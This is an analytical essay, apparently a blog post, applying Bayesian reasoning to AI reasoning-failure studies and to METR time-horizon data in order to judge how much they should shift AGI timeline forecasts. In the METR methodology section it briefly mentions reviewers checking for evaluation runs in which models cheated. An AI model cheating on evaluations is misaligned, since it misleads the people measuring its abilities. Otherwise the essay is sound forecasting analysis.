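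The result is quite sensitive to this number. If we keep the 0.95 and change the 0.7 to 0.9, a routine failure raises a 30% prior only to 31%. At 0.5 it raises the prior to 45%, and at 0.2 to 67%. Much of the disagreement between sceptics and their critics arises because they assume different values for this number.

Marcus has a reason for choosing a low one. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise well near their training data and break down outside it. His 1998 paper made the case using multilayer perceptrons, ancestors of today's language models, on simple mathematics and sentence prediction. A year later, he published an experiment in which seven-month-old babies extrapolated in a way that the standard networks of the time could not. On this view, a new failure is another instance of a problem that has persisted through several generations of technology.

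The tests that reveal this weakness have changed over the 28 years because models learned to pass many of the earlier ones, so it is weaker evidence than a weakness that had really persisted. It is also hard to define what counts as "outside the training distribution" for commercial models, and tempting to draw the boundary wherever the model starts to fail. If that boundary keeps moving outwards, how fast it moves matters more to a forecast than the fact that it exists.

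### What makes a result demanding

A result justifies a larger update if it would be unlikely without a barrier. The evidence is stronger if the study tests frontier models, lets them use tools, uses fresh problems and finds no improvement from one model generation to the next.

Many studies test models weaker than the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Few papers report when they ran their tests, so most of these figures rely on an assumed date. For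 the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.5 points.

About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about AI in general. The whole literature is out of date, but Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers with negative conclusions used older models than papers with positive ones. Sceptical researchers therefore don't seem to be choosing weak models to get the answer they want.

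A lasting barrier is, by definition, one that tools would not remove, so a result from a study that bans tools has little bearing on whether such a barrier exists. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, for example, found that open-weight models did worse as they worked through a series of problems, and argues that reliable reasoning will require architectures that can reset their own context partway through. That may be right about the architecture, but a simple program can already give each problem a new prompt, so this is a poor candidate for a lasting barrier. Readers often can't tell whether a study allowed tools. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, only 5.6% of the papers that tested models capable of using tools said whether the models had them.

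Fresh problems rule out contamination, which can lower scores on altered questions whether or not models face a barrier to general reasoning. Eggsyntax tried this by having models run experiments on randomly generated systems, which they could not have seen in training, and work out the rules. This is a better test of general reasoning than another set of reworded school problems. In a note added to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* in December 2025, eggsyntax reported that models could do this for toy scientific domains, but only up to some level of complexity and "not that reliably".

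If more training and scale would eventually fix a weakness, newer models should have less of it. So the best evidence of a barrier would probably be a failure rate that stayed flat across generations while models improved at nearly everything else. But on the planning problems, each newer model's performance dropped less when researchers disguised the names.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) comes closer than most studies to meeting these conditions. It tests ten frontier models from seven companies as agents in the same software, Codex CLI. For each benchmark, it takes 25 tasks and makes 12 altered versions of each, changing one thing at a time. The models' performance still drops, but by very different amounts. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both score 64.0 on the unaltered tasks of the APEX-Agents benchmark, but Qwen's score drops almost three times as much as Hunyuan's when the tasks change.

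A limit common to all language models should affect similarly capable ones by similar amounts, so this difference suggests that training matters a lot. However, a tie on 25 tasks is only rough evidence that two models are equally capable. The evidence on whether newer generations do better is also mixed, since GLM-5.2 improves on its predecessor on APEX-Agents but is the least robust model on the Toolathlon benchmark. A reasonable Bayes factor for this result would be closer to 1.36 than to 4.

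### Five papers with one cause

Suppose five papers each report a routine failure. Multiplying their Bayes factors gives 1.36^5, or about 4.6, which would raise a 30% prior to 66%. Five demanding results would give 4^5, or 1,024, which would raise the same prior to 99.8%. Very few claims in this field deserve that much confidence, so some step in this reasoning must be wrong.

It is a mistake to treat the papers as independent. Multiplying the factors is correct only if, once you know whether there is a barrier, one paper's result doesn't help you predict the next. If all five papers find that irrelevant remarks distract models, then after reading one you would expect the other four to find the same thing, whether or not there is a barrier.

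When results are dependent, the correct method is to ask how probable each new finding was given the earlier ones. Suppose each later paper had a 99% chance of finding the distraction effect if there is a barrier and a 95% chance if there isn't. Each then contributes a factor of only 1.04. The five papers together give 1.36 × 1.04^4, or about 1.6, which raises the probability to 41% instead of 66%. The later papers make it more certain that the weakness is real but provide little evidence about whether it will last.

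Different failures often seem to share causes. Song and colleagues trace a wide range of failures, including poor working memory and trouble switching between tasks, to a few features of language models, such as how attention spreads out on complex tasks and training to predict the next token. If most meaning-preserving changes are interchangeable ways of adding noise, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest, a paper about paraphrases and a paper about formatting may be measuring the same thing, though misspellings are probably an exception.

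Testing many models doesn't solve the problem either, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Some of the excess must come from wrong options that would tempt anyone, but models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of the trend.

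*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts a number on this for forecasting. GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model each predicted the outcomes of 568 questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. For human forecasters, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. A standard formula converts a correlation r between k forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

equivalent number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

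Three people with correlations in the human range count as 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters. The three models count as only 1.2, and at the same correlation even a thousand models would count as only 1.3. Altered reasoning problems are a different task, so the correlation may differ, but a paper that reports failures in ten models doesn't provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

When many failures have one cause, they can also disappear together, as several did after reasoning models arrived.

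### Failures that someone went looking for

Song and colleagues say research on reasoning failures usually starts with simple, intuitive tests that expose a glaring mistake, and larger studies follow. This approach finds weaknesses efficiently, but it also means the published failures are not a random sample of what models do.

Suppose a team tries several alterations and publishes only one that breaks the model. The reader then knows only that at least one alteration broke it. If each alteration breaks the model with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k alterations does so is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table applies this formula to the demanding result, where p is 0.8 with a barrier and 0.2 without one.

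| Alterations tried | Chance of a failure to publish, with a barrier | Without a barrier | Bayes factor | A 30% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 63% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 2.7 | 53% |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 67% | 1.5 | 39% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 89% | 1.1 | 32% |

After five attempts, a demanding result justifies an update only slightly larger than a routine one does. A routine result that took five attempts justifies almost no update, because a failure was almost certain either way.

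The unpublished passes could reverse the conclusion. With these numbers, one failure and four passes have a combined Bayes factor of 4 × (1/4)^4, or 1/64, which would lower a 30% prior to below 1%. That drop is too large, since five tests of one model aren't really independent, but the probability should still fall. A reader who sees only the failure would raise it instead.

Outsiders rarely know how many alterations a team tried, so a study is more informative when it reports a whole set of them, including the ones that models handled well, than when it reports only a headline failure. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* reports such a set.

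*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes the extreme case, a test built entirely from questions that a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero, and very similar models will also do badly, whatever their ability. Bowman adds that a careful person could also score zero on a test built this way, because people sometimes disagree about the right answer and the test could consist of exactly those questions.

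Repeated citation also gives old failures more weight than they deserve. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding text to reading passages could make the best systems of the time answer questions incorrectly. One system's score fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, yet Bowman found prominent papers still citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Someone who counted each citation as a new failure would update repeatedly on a single experiment whose result no longer applied to the best models.

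### The updates that eggsyntax published

Few people publish their probabilities both before and after seeing new evidence, so eggsyntax's estimates are unusually useful. The original post gave five estimates in June 2024, and the follow-up revised them that November. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the Bayes factor implied by each revision. For the claim about AI research, the odds rose from 1.86 (0.65 / 0.35) to 4 (0.8 / 0.2), so the factor is about 2.2.

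| Claim | June 2024 | November 2024 | Implied Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current architecture, with tools, will be able to do original AI research | 65% | 80% | 2.2 |
| Language models alone will reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% | 2.3 |
| The next generation, with Python, will reach 85% on ARC | 60% | 75% | 2.0 |
| The generation after that, with Python, will reach 85% on ARC | 75% | 90% | 3.0 |

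The remaining estimate, that models would keep improving at block puzzles and ARC as they scaled, rose from 75% to 100% because the improvement had already happened.

The revisions look cautious given what prompted them. o1-preview brought a large improvement on the disguised block problems and raised OpenAI's score on the public ARC puzzles from 9% to 21%. The original post's third piece of evidence, a study of scheduling, had weakened almost immediately, when a commenter pointed out that it was full of errors. If these three developments had been independent and equally important, each would have multiplied the estimate for AI research by only about 1.3.

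The factor of 3 is the least reliable of the four. Eggsyntax put a question mark after the 90% and felt less sure of it than of the others. Small changes in a probability near 0% or 100% also change the factor a lot. For example, an estimate of 88% instead of 90% would have implied a factor of 2.4 instead of 3.

The claim about AI research is closest to the question of a lasting barrier, but it is also the vaguest. Eggsyntax wrote that it "isn't really operationalizable" and was not willing to bet on either side of it at 65%. The factor of 2.2 gives a sense of scale but should not be treated as a measurement. Someone who gave a barrier a 30% chance and applied the same factor against it would have lowered that chance to about 17%. On the same scale, it would take two or three independent routine failures to cancel out the good news of autumn 2024.

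### Can a failure count when a success would not?

In *Surprising LLM Reasoning Failures Make Me Think We Still Need Qualitative Breakthroughs for AGI* (April 2025), Kaj Sotala argued that a set of simple failures was strong evidence that language models would not reach AGI without a new breakthrough. He also wrote that if later models succeeded at the same tasks, this would be "zero evidence" in the other direction.

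One task was to find the fewest moves between two arrangements of a sliding puzzle with six named pieces on a three-by-three grid. The answer is 15, because the pieces start a total of 15 squares from their targets and can reach them without any piece moving in the wrong direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves and lost track of pieces, although its reasoning included claims to have checked the solution several times. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move answer, described as "carefully reasoned and optimized". But when Sotala first asked Claude how one might solve such a puzzle in general, then gave it the pieces, it wrote a program and found the 15 moves.

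Other failures came from ordinary use. Models instructed to ask one question at a time asked several. In a story, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in the pocket, and Claude later had her touch the object as if she were still wearing the jacket. Sotala thought developers could easily train away any of these mistakes, but he was worried because all the existing training had not generalised to tasks that an elementary-school pupil could often do.

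There is a rule for checking whether a failure can count so much and a success so little. Before a test, your expected belief after it must equal your belief now:

belief now = P(failure) × belief after a failure + P(success) × belief after a success

Your current forecast should equal the average forecast you expect to hold after the test. If the two differed, you could predict which way the test would move you on average, and you should already have changed your forecast. Statisticians call this equality the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses it to measure whether language models stick to their existing beliefs as they reason.

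Take the claim that the current approach can reach AGI without a breakthrough, and suppose, for illustration, that someone gives it 50%. This person thinks that a model has a 20% chance of failing a simple test and would drop to 20% if it did. Then

0.5 = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (belief after a success)

so a success must raise the belief to 57.5%. If a success would leave it at 50%, the expected belief after the test is 44%, and the person should drop to 44% before running it.

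Sotala is therefore right about part of the asymmetry. If you expect a model to pass, a failure should change your view a lot and a pass only a little. But a success on the original tests, when he ran them, would still have had to count as some evidence.

We can also use the rule to check the routine result. If a failure has a probability of 0.95 with a barrier and 0.7 without, a pass has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.3, and should lower a 30% prior that the barrier exists to 7%. A sceptic who would dismiss the pass doesn't really believe the 0.95. Lowering that number towards 0.7 weakens the evidence from both a pass and a failure.

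Eggsyntax's original post comes out fairly well here, because it said in advance what each outcome would mean. A much better next generation would favour general reasoning, while little improvement would strengthen the arguments of Chollet and Kambhampati. As a rough check, suppose that the 75% estimate for continued improvement was the chance of good news, and that good news would raise the estimate for AI research from 65% to 80%. Bad news would then have had to lower it to 20%. That is a big drop, but a believable one for someone who took the sceptics seriously. (The actual news was much better than mere improvement, so the calculation is only approximate.)

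Sotala's "zero evidence" was about later models, though, because developers might read the essay and train their models on its examples. Such training can't explain some of the successes that readers reported in the comments. One reader found that o1, a model from 2024, solved the sliding puzzle by writing and running a search program. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which came out at about the same time as the essay, solved it too. These successes deserve some weight, though they may deserve less than a solution without code, since search is a standard programming technique. Still, choosing the right technique unprompted was what Sotala had found Claude failing to do.

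In the comments, eggsyntax pointed to the long record of failed predictions about what language models would never do. Sotala replied that he was not making that kind of prediction. He expected models to master these tasks and go on showing "puzzling deficiencies" in others. He countered that people had also greeted each new model as the one that could finally reason, and that each had gone on making strange mistakes.

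That is a fair point about hype, but the prediction is too safe to be very informative. Some puzzling deficiency will turn up in almost any model, with or without a barrier, so finding one has a Bayes factor close to 1. It would be more useful to predict how many of, say, 50 new and simple tasks the next model will fail.

Sotala did make some riskier commitments. He said he would update if scaling started improving generalisation again at its old rate. He also expected models to keep improving at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, "while failing to produce much in the way of novel results" or generalising beyond those fields. Models have since produced important new mathematics, so he was wrong about novel results. His prediction about generalising beyond those fields is still open.

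Sotala's essay originally gave 70% confidence that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. A commenter argued that these models had not yet had much training of the relevant kind. When Sotala tried to imagine how they might succeed, he thought of several general self-checking habits that developers could teach them, and he cut the figure to 30% at most. That revision implies a Bayes factor of at least 5.4, larger than the factor for any of eggsyntax's revisions. It came from thinking harder about the other hypothesis, without any new experiment.

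### When training makes a later pass uninformative

A pass on a published test is uninformative if the model would have passed whether or not it could reason generally. Training on the test can bring this about. Let t be the probability that the developer trained the model on the published examples or close copies, and assume that such training guarantees a pass. Let a be the chance that an untrained model passes if the current approach can reach AGI, and b the chance if it can't. The Bayes factor for a pass is then

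(t + (1 − t) × a) / (t + (1 − t) × b)

Take someone whose belief in the current approach has fallen to 20% after a failure. With illustrative values of 0.8 for a and 0.3 for b, a later pass has these effects:

| Chance that the model trained on the test | Bayes factor for a pass | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7 | 40% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 26% |
| 90% | 1.05 | 21% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% |

Sotala's "zero evidence" is thus correct only in the bottom row, where training on the examples is certain, though it is nearly correct at 90%. Nobody outside a company knows t, but published tests do spread. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 255 studies, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to ChatGPT and similar models within a year. A later failure, by contrast, is more informative if the model had the chance to learn the answer.

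Testers can recover most of the lost information by changing the problems again. In a study that Sotala quotes, researchers trained models on logic puzzles until they were almost perfect, then changed the puzzles slightly. The models struggled with the changed puzzles, so a pass on the originals would have been misleading. But the training also improved the models' performance on puzzles they had not seen, so even deliberate training on a test can produce some general ability along with the memorised answers.

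In March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Successes like this are also a selected sample, but selection weakens them much less as evidence than it weakens failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving such a problem if there is a lasting barrier and a 1 in 100 chance if there isn't. A success on a single attempt then has a Bayes factor of 100 against the barrier. If people try 100 problems and report only a success, the chance of at least one success is about 1% with a barrier and 63% without, so the factor is still 64. Selection ruins the evidence from failures because failures are common with or without a barrier, whereas a barrier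 should make original mathematics very rare even over many attempts.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only rearrange answers they have seen. It is weaker evidence against Sotala's narrower worry, because he expected training to work in some fields, including mathematics.

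## How should the update carry over to timelines?

With the illustrative numbers used here, a routine brittle result should delay the median date for AGI by about nine months, and a demanding one by nearly four years. The delay comes from the chance that brittleness is a sign of a lasting barrier. If it is ordinary unreliability, which shrinks as models improve, the delay is closer to a few months. Forecasters seem to pay little attention to perturbation tests. They track the length of the tasks that models can complete and how much AI speeds up research, and in 2026 they moved some of their dates more than a year earlier because of that evidence.

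### Weighting two timelines

Someone who is unsure whether language models face a lasting barrier has two timelines in mind, one with the barrier and one without. The forecast is their weighted average:

P(AGI by 2030) = P(no barrier) × P(AGI by 2030, given no barrier) + P(barrier) × P(AGI by 2030, given a barrier)

Suppose that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by the start of 2030 if there is no barrier and a 15% chance if there is one. The 15% allows for the kind of breakthrough that Scott Alexander thinks could come soon. If the probability of a barrier is 30%, the overall chance of AGI by then is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15%, or 46.5%. A routine failure raises the probability of a barrier from 30% to 37%, which lowers the overall chance to about 43%. A demanding failure raises the probability of a barrier from 30% to 63%, which lowers the overall chance to about 32%.

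To find the median date, we also need the chances for a later year. Suppose they rise evenly from 2030, reaching 80% by the start of 2035 without a barrier and 35% with one.

| Probability of a barrier | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2035 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46.5% | 66.5% | November 2030 |
| 37%, after a routine failure | 43% | 63% | August 2031 |
| 63%, after a demanding failure | 32% | 52% | August 2034 |

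Each percentage point added to the probability of a barrier lowers the chance of AGI by 2030 by 0.45 points, because the forecasts with and without a barrier are 45 points apart at that date. For someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance without a barrier and 10% with one, even the demanding failure lowers the overall chance only from 17% to about 14%. Brittle results therefore lower forecasts most for people who would otherwise expect AGI soon.

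A brittle result can also change the timeline if there is no barrier, because the weakness might be fixable but take six months of extra work. If the chance of AGI without a barrier is rising by about ten points a year around 2030, that delay lowers it from 60% to 55%, and the overall chance after a routine failure falls from 43% to 40%.

### Brittleness as unreliability

The rival explanation is that models have the abilities they need but make too many mistakes. In Douglas and Bricken's example from *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a model with a 5% error rate per step finishes a 15-step task 46% of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 68%, and halving it again raises it to 83%. Each halving roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate.

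On this reading there is only one timeline, and the forecaster needs to know how fast the error rate is falling. Learning that models fail twice as often as the forecaster had thought would push the forecast back by the time the error rate takes to halve. A study that finds the error rate the forecaster already expected should not change the forecast.

If this reading is right, task lengths should keep growing at a steady pace, and failures should be scattered across tasks of similar length instead of recurring on the same ones. A barrier gives no reason to expect either. The best-known data on both come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.

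### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR explains how it estimates time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates instead.
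2. A model attempts each task six times, with tools and software that manages its work. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do two hours of anyone's job. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people METR times don't know the project in advance, so they resemble new hires more than experienced staff.

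In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023, and every 89 days for those released since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Less than three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

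That jump surprised Ajeya Cotra, a careful forecaster who now works at METR. In January, she had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. By early March, she thought that forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

The measurements had also become very uncertain by then. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR's staff warned people not to rely on the latest figures, and one of them, David Rein, stressed how noisy they were, according to Understanding AI. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

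METR then wrote longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

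These failures bear more directly on AGI than misspelled words do, since choosing what to test is a large part of research. We would also expect them if developers have mostly trained models on work that a program can check. The speed at which results improve should help show whether the failures reflect a barrier or a gap in training, but we have only one round of results so far.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

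METR's first estimate of the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 was only 27 minutes, about an eleventh of its 50% horizon. An earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, so Opus 4.5 could do longer tasks but was no more dependable on short ones.

The gap would be much smaller if a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its 50% horizon would then be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon (ln(0.5) / ln(0.8)). The wider gap suggests that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for the model.

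METR's results for GPT-5 support the same conclusion. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of its six attempts at a task had had an even chance of success, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks (2 × 0.5^6). So simple unreliability cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-5 could not do some of the tasks even with repeated attempts.

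METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, which means that later models tend to succeed at tasks that earlier models always failed. An elevenfold gap between the two horizons is about 3.5 doublings, so at 89 to 131 days per doubling, the 80% horizon reaches a given length 10 to 15 months after the 50% horizon does.

A forecaster therefore has to decide how reliable an AI system must be before it counts as having the stated ability. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the forecast date by about a year. Requiring 99% might add several more years, but nobody has good data on how many. The curve that fits Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons would put its 99% horizon at about six seconds, which is too far outside the data to be reliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short.

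### How far to trust the trend

Statisticians have found more problems with the level of the horizons than with their growth. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from a few people or an educated guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for that uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who failed a task, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

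A constant error of 2.3 times shifts forecast dates by only about five months, because it amounts to 1.2 doublings at 131 days each. A bias that grew with task length would matter more, because it would distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such bias: METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether multiplying a time horizon by a given factor always reflects the same gain in ability. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found almost no increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This weakens any forecast that relies on how fast horizons grew when they were short. It also makes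 the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 unreliable, because at 27 minutes it falls within the range where a small change in ability can change the estimate a lot.

The most damaging criticism concerns performance outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizon estimates with figures OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their own research. METR has not measured all the relevant models, so Naam estimates their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, these estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models at the start of September, the estimate was 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios put OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes and Google's at about 9.

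Some of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could have finished, an objection Naam discusses. The 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to such tasks. If 15% of real requests are impossible or too vague to complete, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve for Opus 4.5, that lowers the horizon from 27 minutes to about two and a half, although the model is no less capable. An effect of that size would account for a factor of eleven in the gap and leave a factor of three unexplained.

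Even if the whole gap is real, a constant 33-fold gap adds only five doublings, or just under two years at METR's slower rate. Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more, because if horizons take longer to double on real work than on test tasks, the delay grows every year. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, but four months of data from one company can't establish that the doubling time is longer. A sceptic should watch the doubling time on real work most closely.

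Abilities are also uneven in OpenAI's data. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved checking on a training run, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. A single horizon averages over differences like these, as warned by METR, which expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

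### From more code to finished products

Speeding up one part of a job also produces a smaller gain in finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it, and writing code faster doesn't speed up those steps.

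OpenAI expects something similar in its own research. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress would probably lag behind those measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. The company still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Naam's data on research tasks come from a second OpenAI report, published that November.

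The effect on a timeline is easiest to see in a simple model that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. This forecasting group wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development within about two years. The group's model tracks "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until uplift is high enough for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to code.

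Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that current uplift is 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the required uplift is 20. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

Now replace the uplift of 2 with 1.3, to match the 30% rise in releases. The quantity starts at 0.3 instead of 1 and needs another 1.7 doublings, which adds about nine months. Doubling the doubling time to ten months would add 21. Neither change requires a barrier. (The comparison is rough, since the model is about coding speed inside AI companies and the study counted releases by programmers elsewhere.)

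Progress can still be very fast despite this shrinkage. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive while only doubling the pace at which the company's models improve. Most of the gain disappears because research also needs computing power for training and experiments, and because each new idea is harder to find than the last. A doubling would still bring most forecasts forward.

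### What moved the forecasts

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons when it revises a forecast, so readers can see what evidence mattered. The table includes two earlier revisions by Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters.

| Date | Forecast | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland's median for AGI is 2033 | Corrections to the group's model; a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down |
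| November 2025 | Lifland's median for AGI is 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; the quality of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Coding uplift and revenue, added to time horizons |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic |

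Some of the movement in timelines reflects judgement about what a milestone requires. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 12 doublings from Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, models would reach it in late 2029. Requiring three years of work would add only six months. His median was earlier than either date, partly because the group allows for doublings getting faster.

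The November revision was the largest. After months inside Anthropic, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's findings put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, they had judged that actual progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

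Others drew similar conclusions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an "intelligence explosion", in which automated research keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, moved only a little, because he had already believed what people inside the companies were saying.

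Outsiders can't fully check this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. Someone who revises a timeline because of the report is largely trusting METR's judgement. The report still deserves more weight than a typical perturbation test because it directly addresses the pace of AI research, which forecasters would otherwise have to infer from results on altered school problems.

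### Optimists, sceptics and what they are predicting

Two founders of Google DeepMind have also shortened their estimates or restated short ones. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and said he was "updating nearer and nearer". According to Digg, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50% on 25 November, with a provisional figure of 65%.

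Legg's figure limits how probable a barrier can be. Suppose Minimal AGI had a 5% chance of arriving before 2028 if there is a barrier. Even if it were certain to arrive by then without one, the probability of a barrier could be at most 37% for the total to be 65%. But Hassabis uses a higher standard, the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity. That would test reasoning in unfamiliar territory far better than any reworded problem, and one can expect a model to reach Legg's milestone while failing this test.

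Most academic researchers seemed much more doubtful in early 2025. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, as reported by Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. (The headline describes a forecast from January 2026 that Kokotajlo has since abandoned.)

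The survey's 76% is the share of respondents who thought AGI by scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely", not the probability of a lasting barrier. Someone who answered "unlikely" might put the chance at 10% or 40%. The question also covered only scaling, while a lasting barrier must withstand new training methods and tools as well. Respondents gave no dates, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect someone to find the missing idea by 2028. The survey also came out in March 2025, before the olympiad medals and the new mathematical proofs.

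Sceptics with longer timelines often have reasons unrelated to brittleness. Tim Dettmers, who studies efficient AI hardware, predicted in December 2025 that progress would stall by 2027 because each generation of chips gains less performance while using more power and silicon. Voss also cites Dettmers's argument that AGI would need to handle the physical world, where collecting training data is expensive. Results on reasoning tests, good or bad, would do little to change that view.

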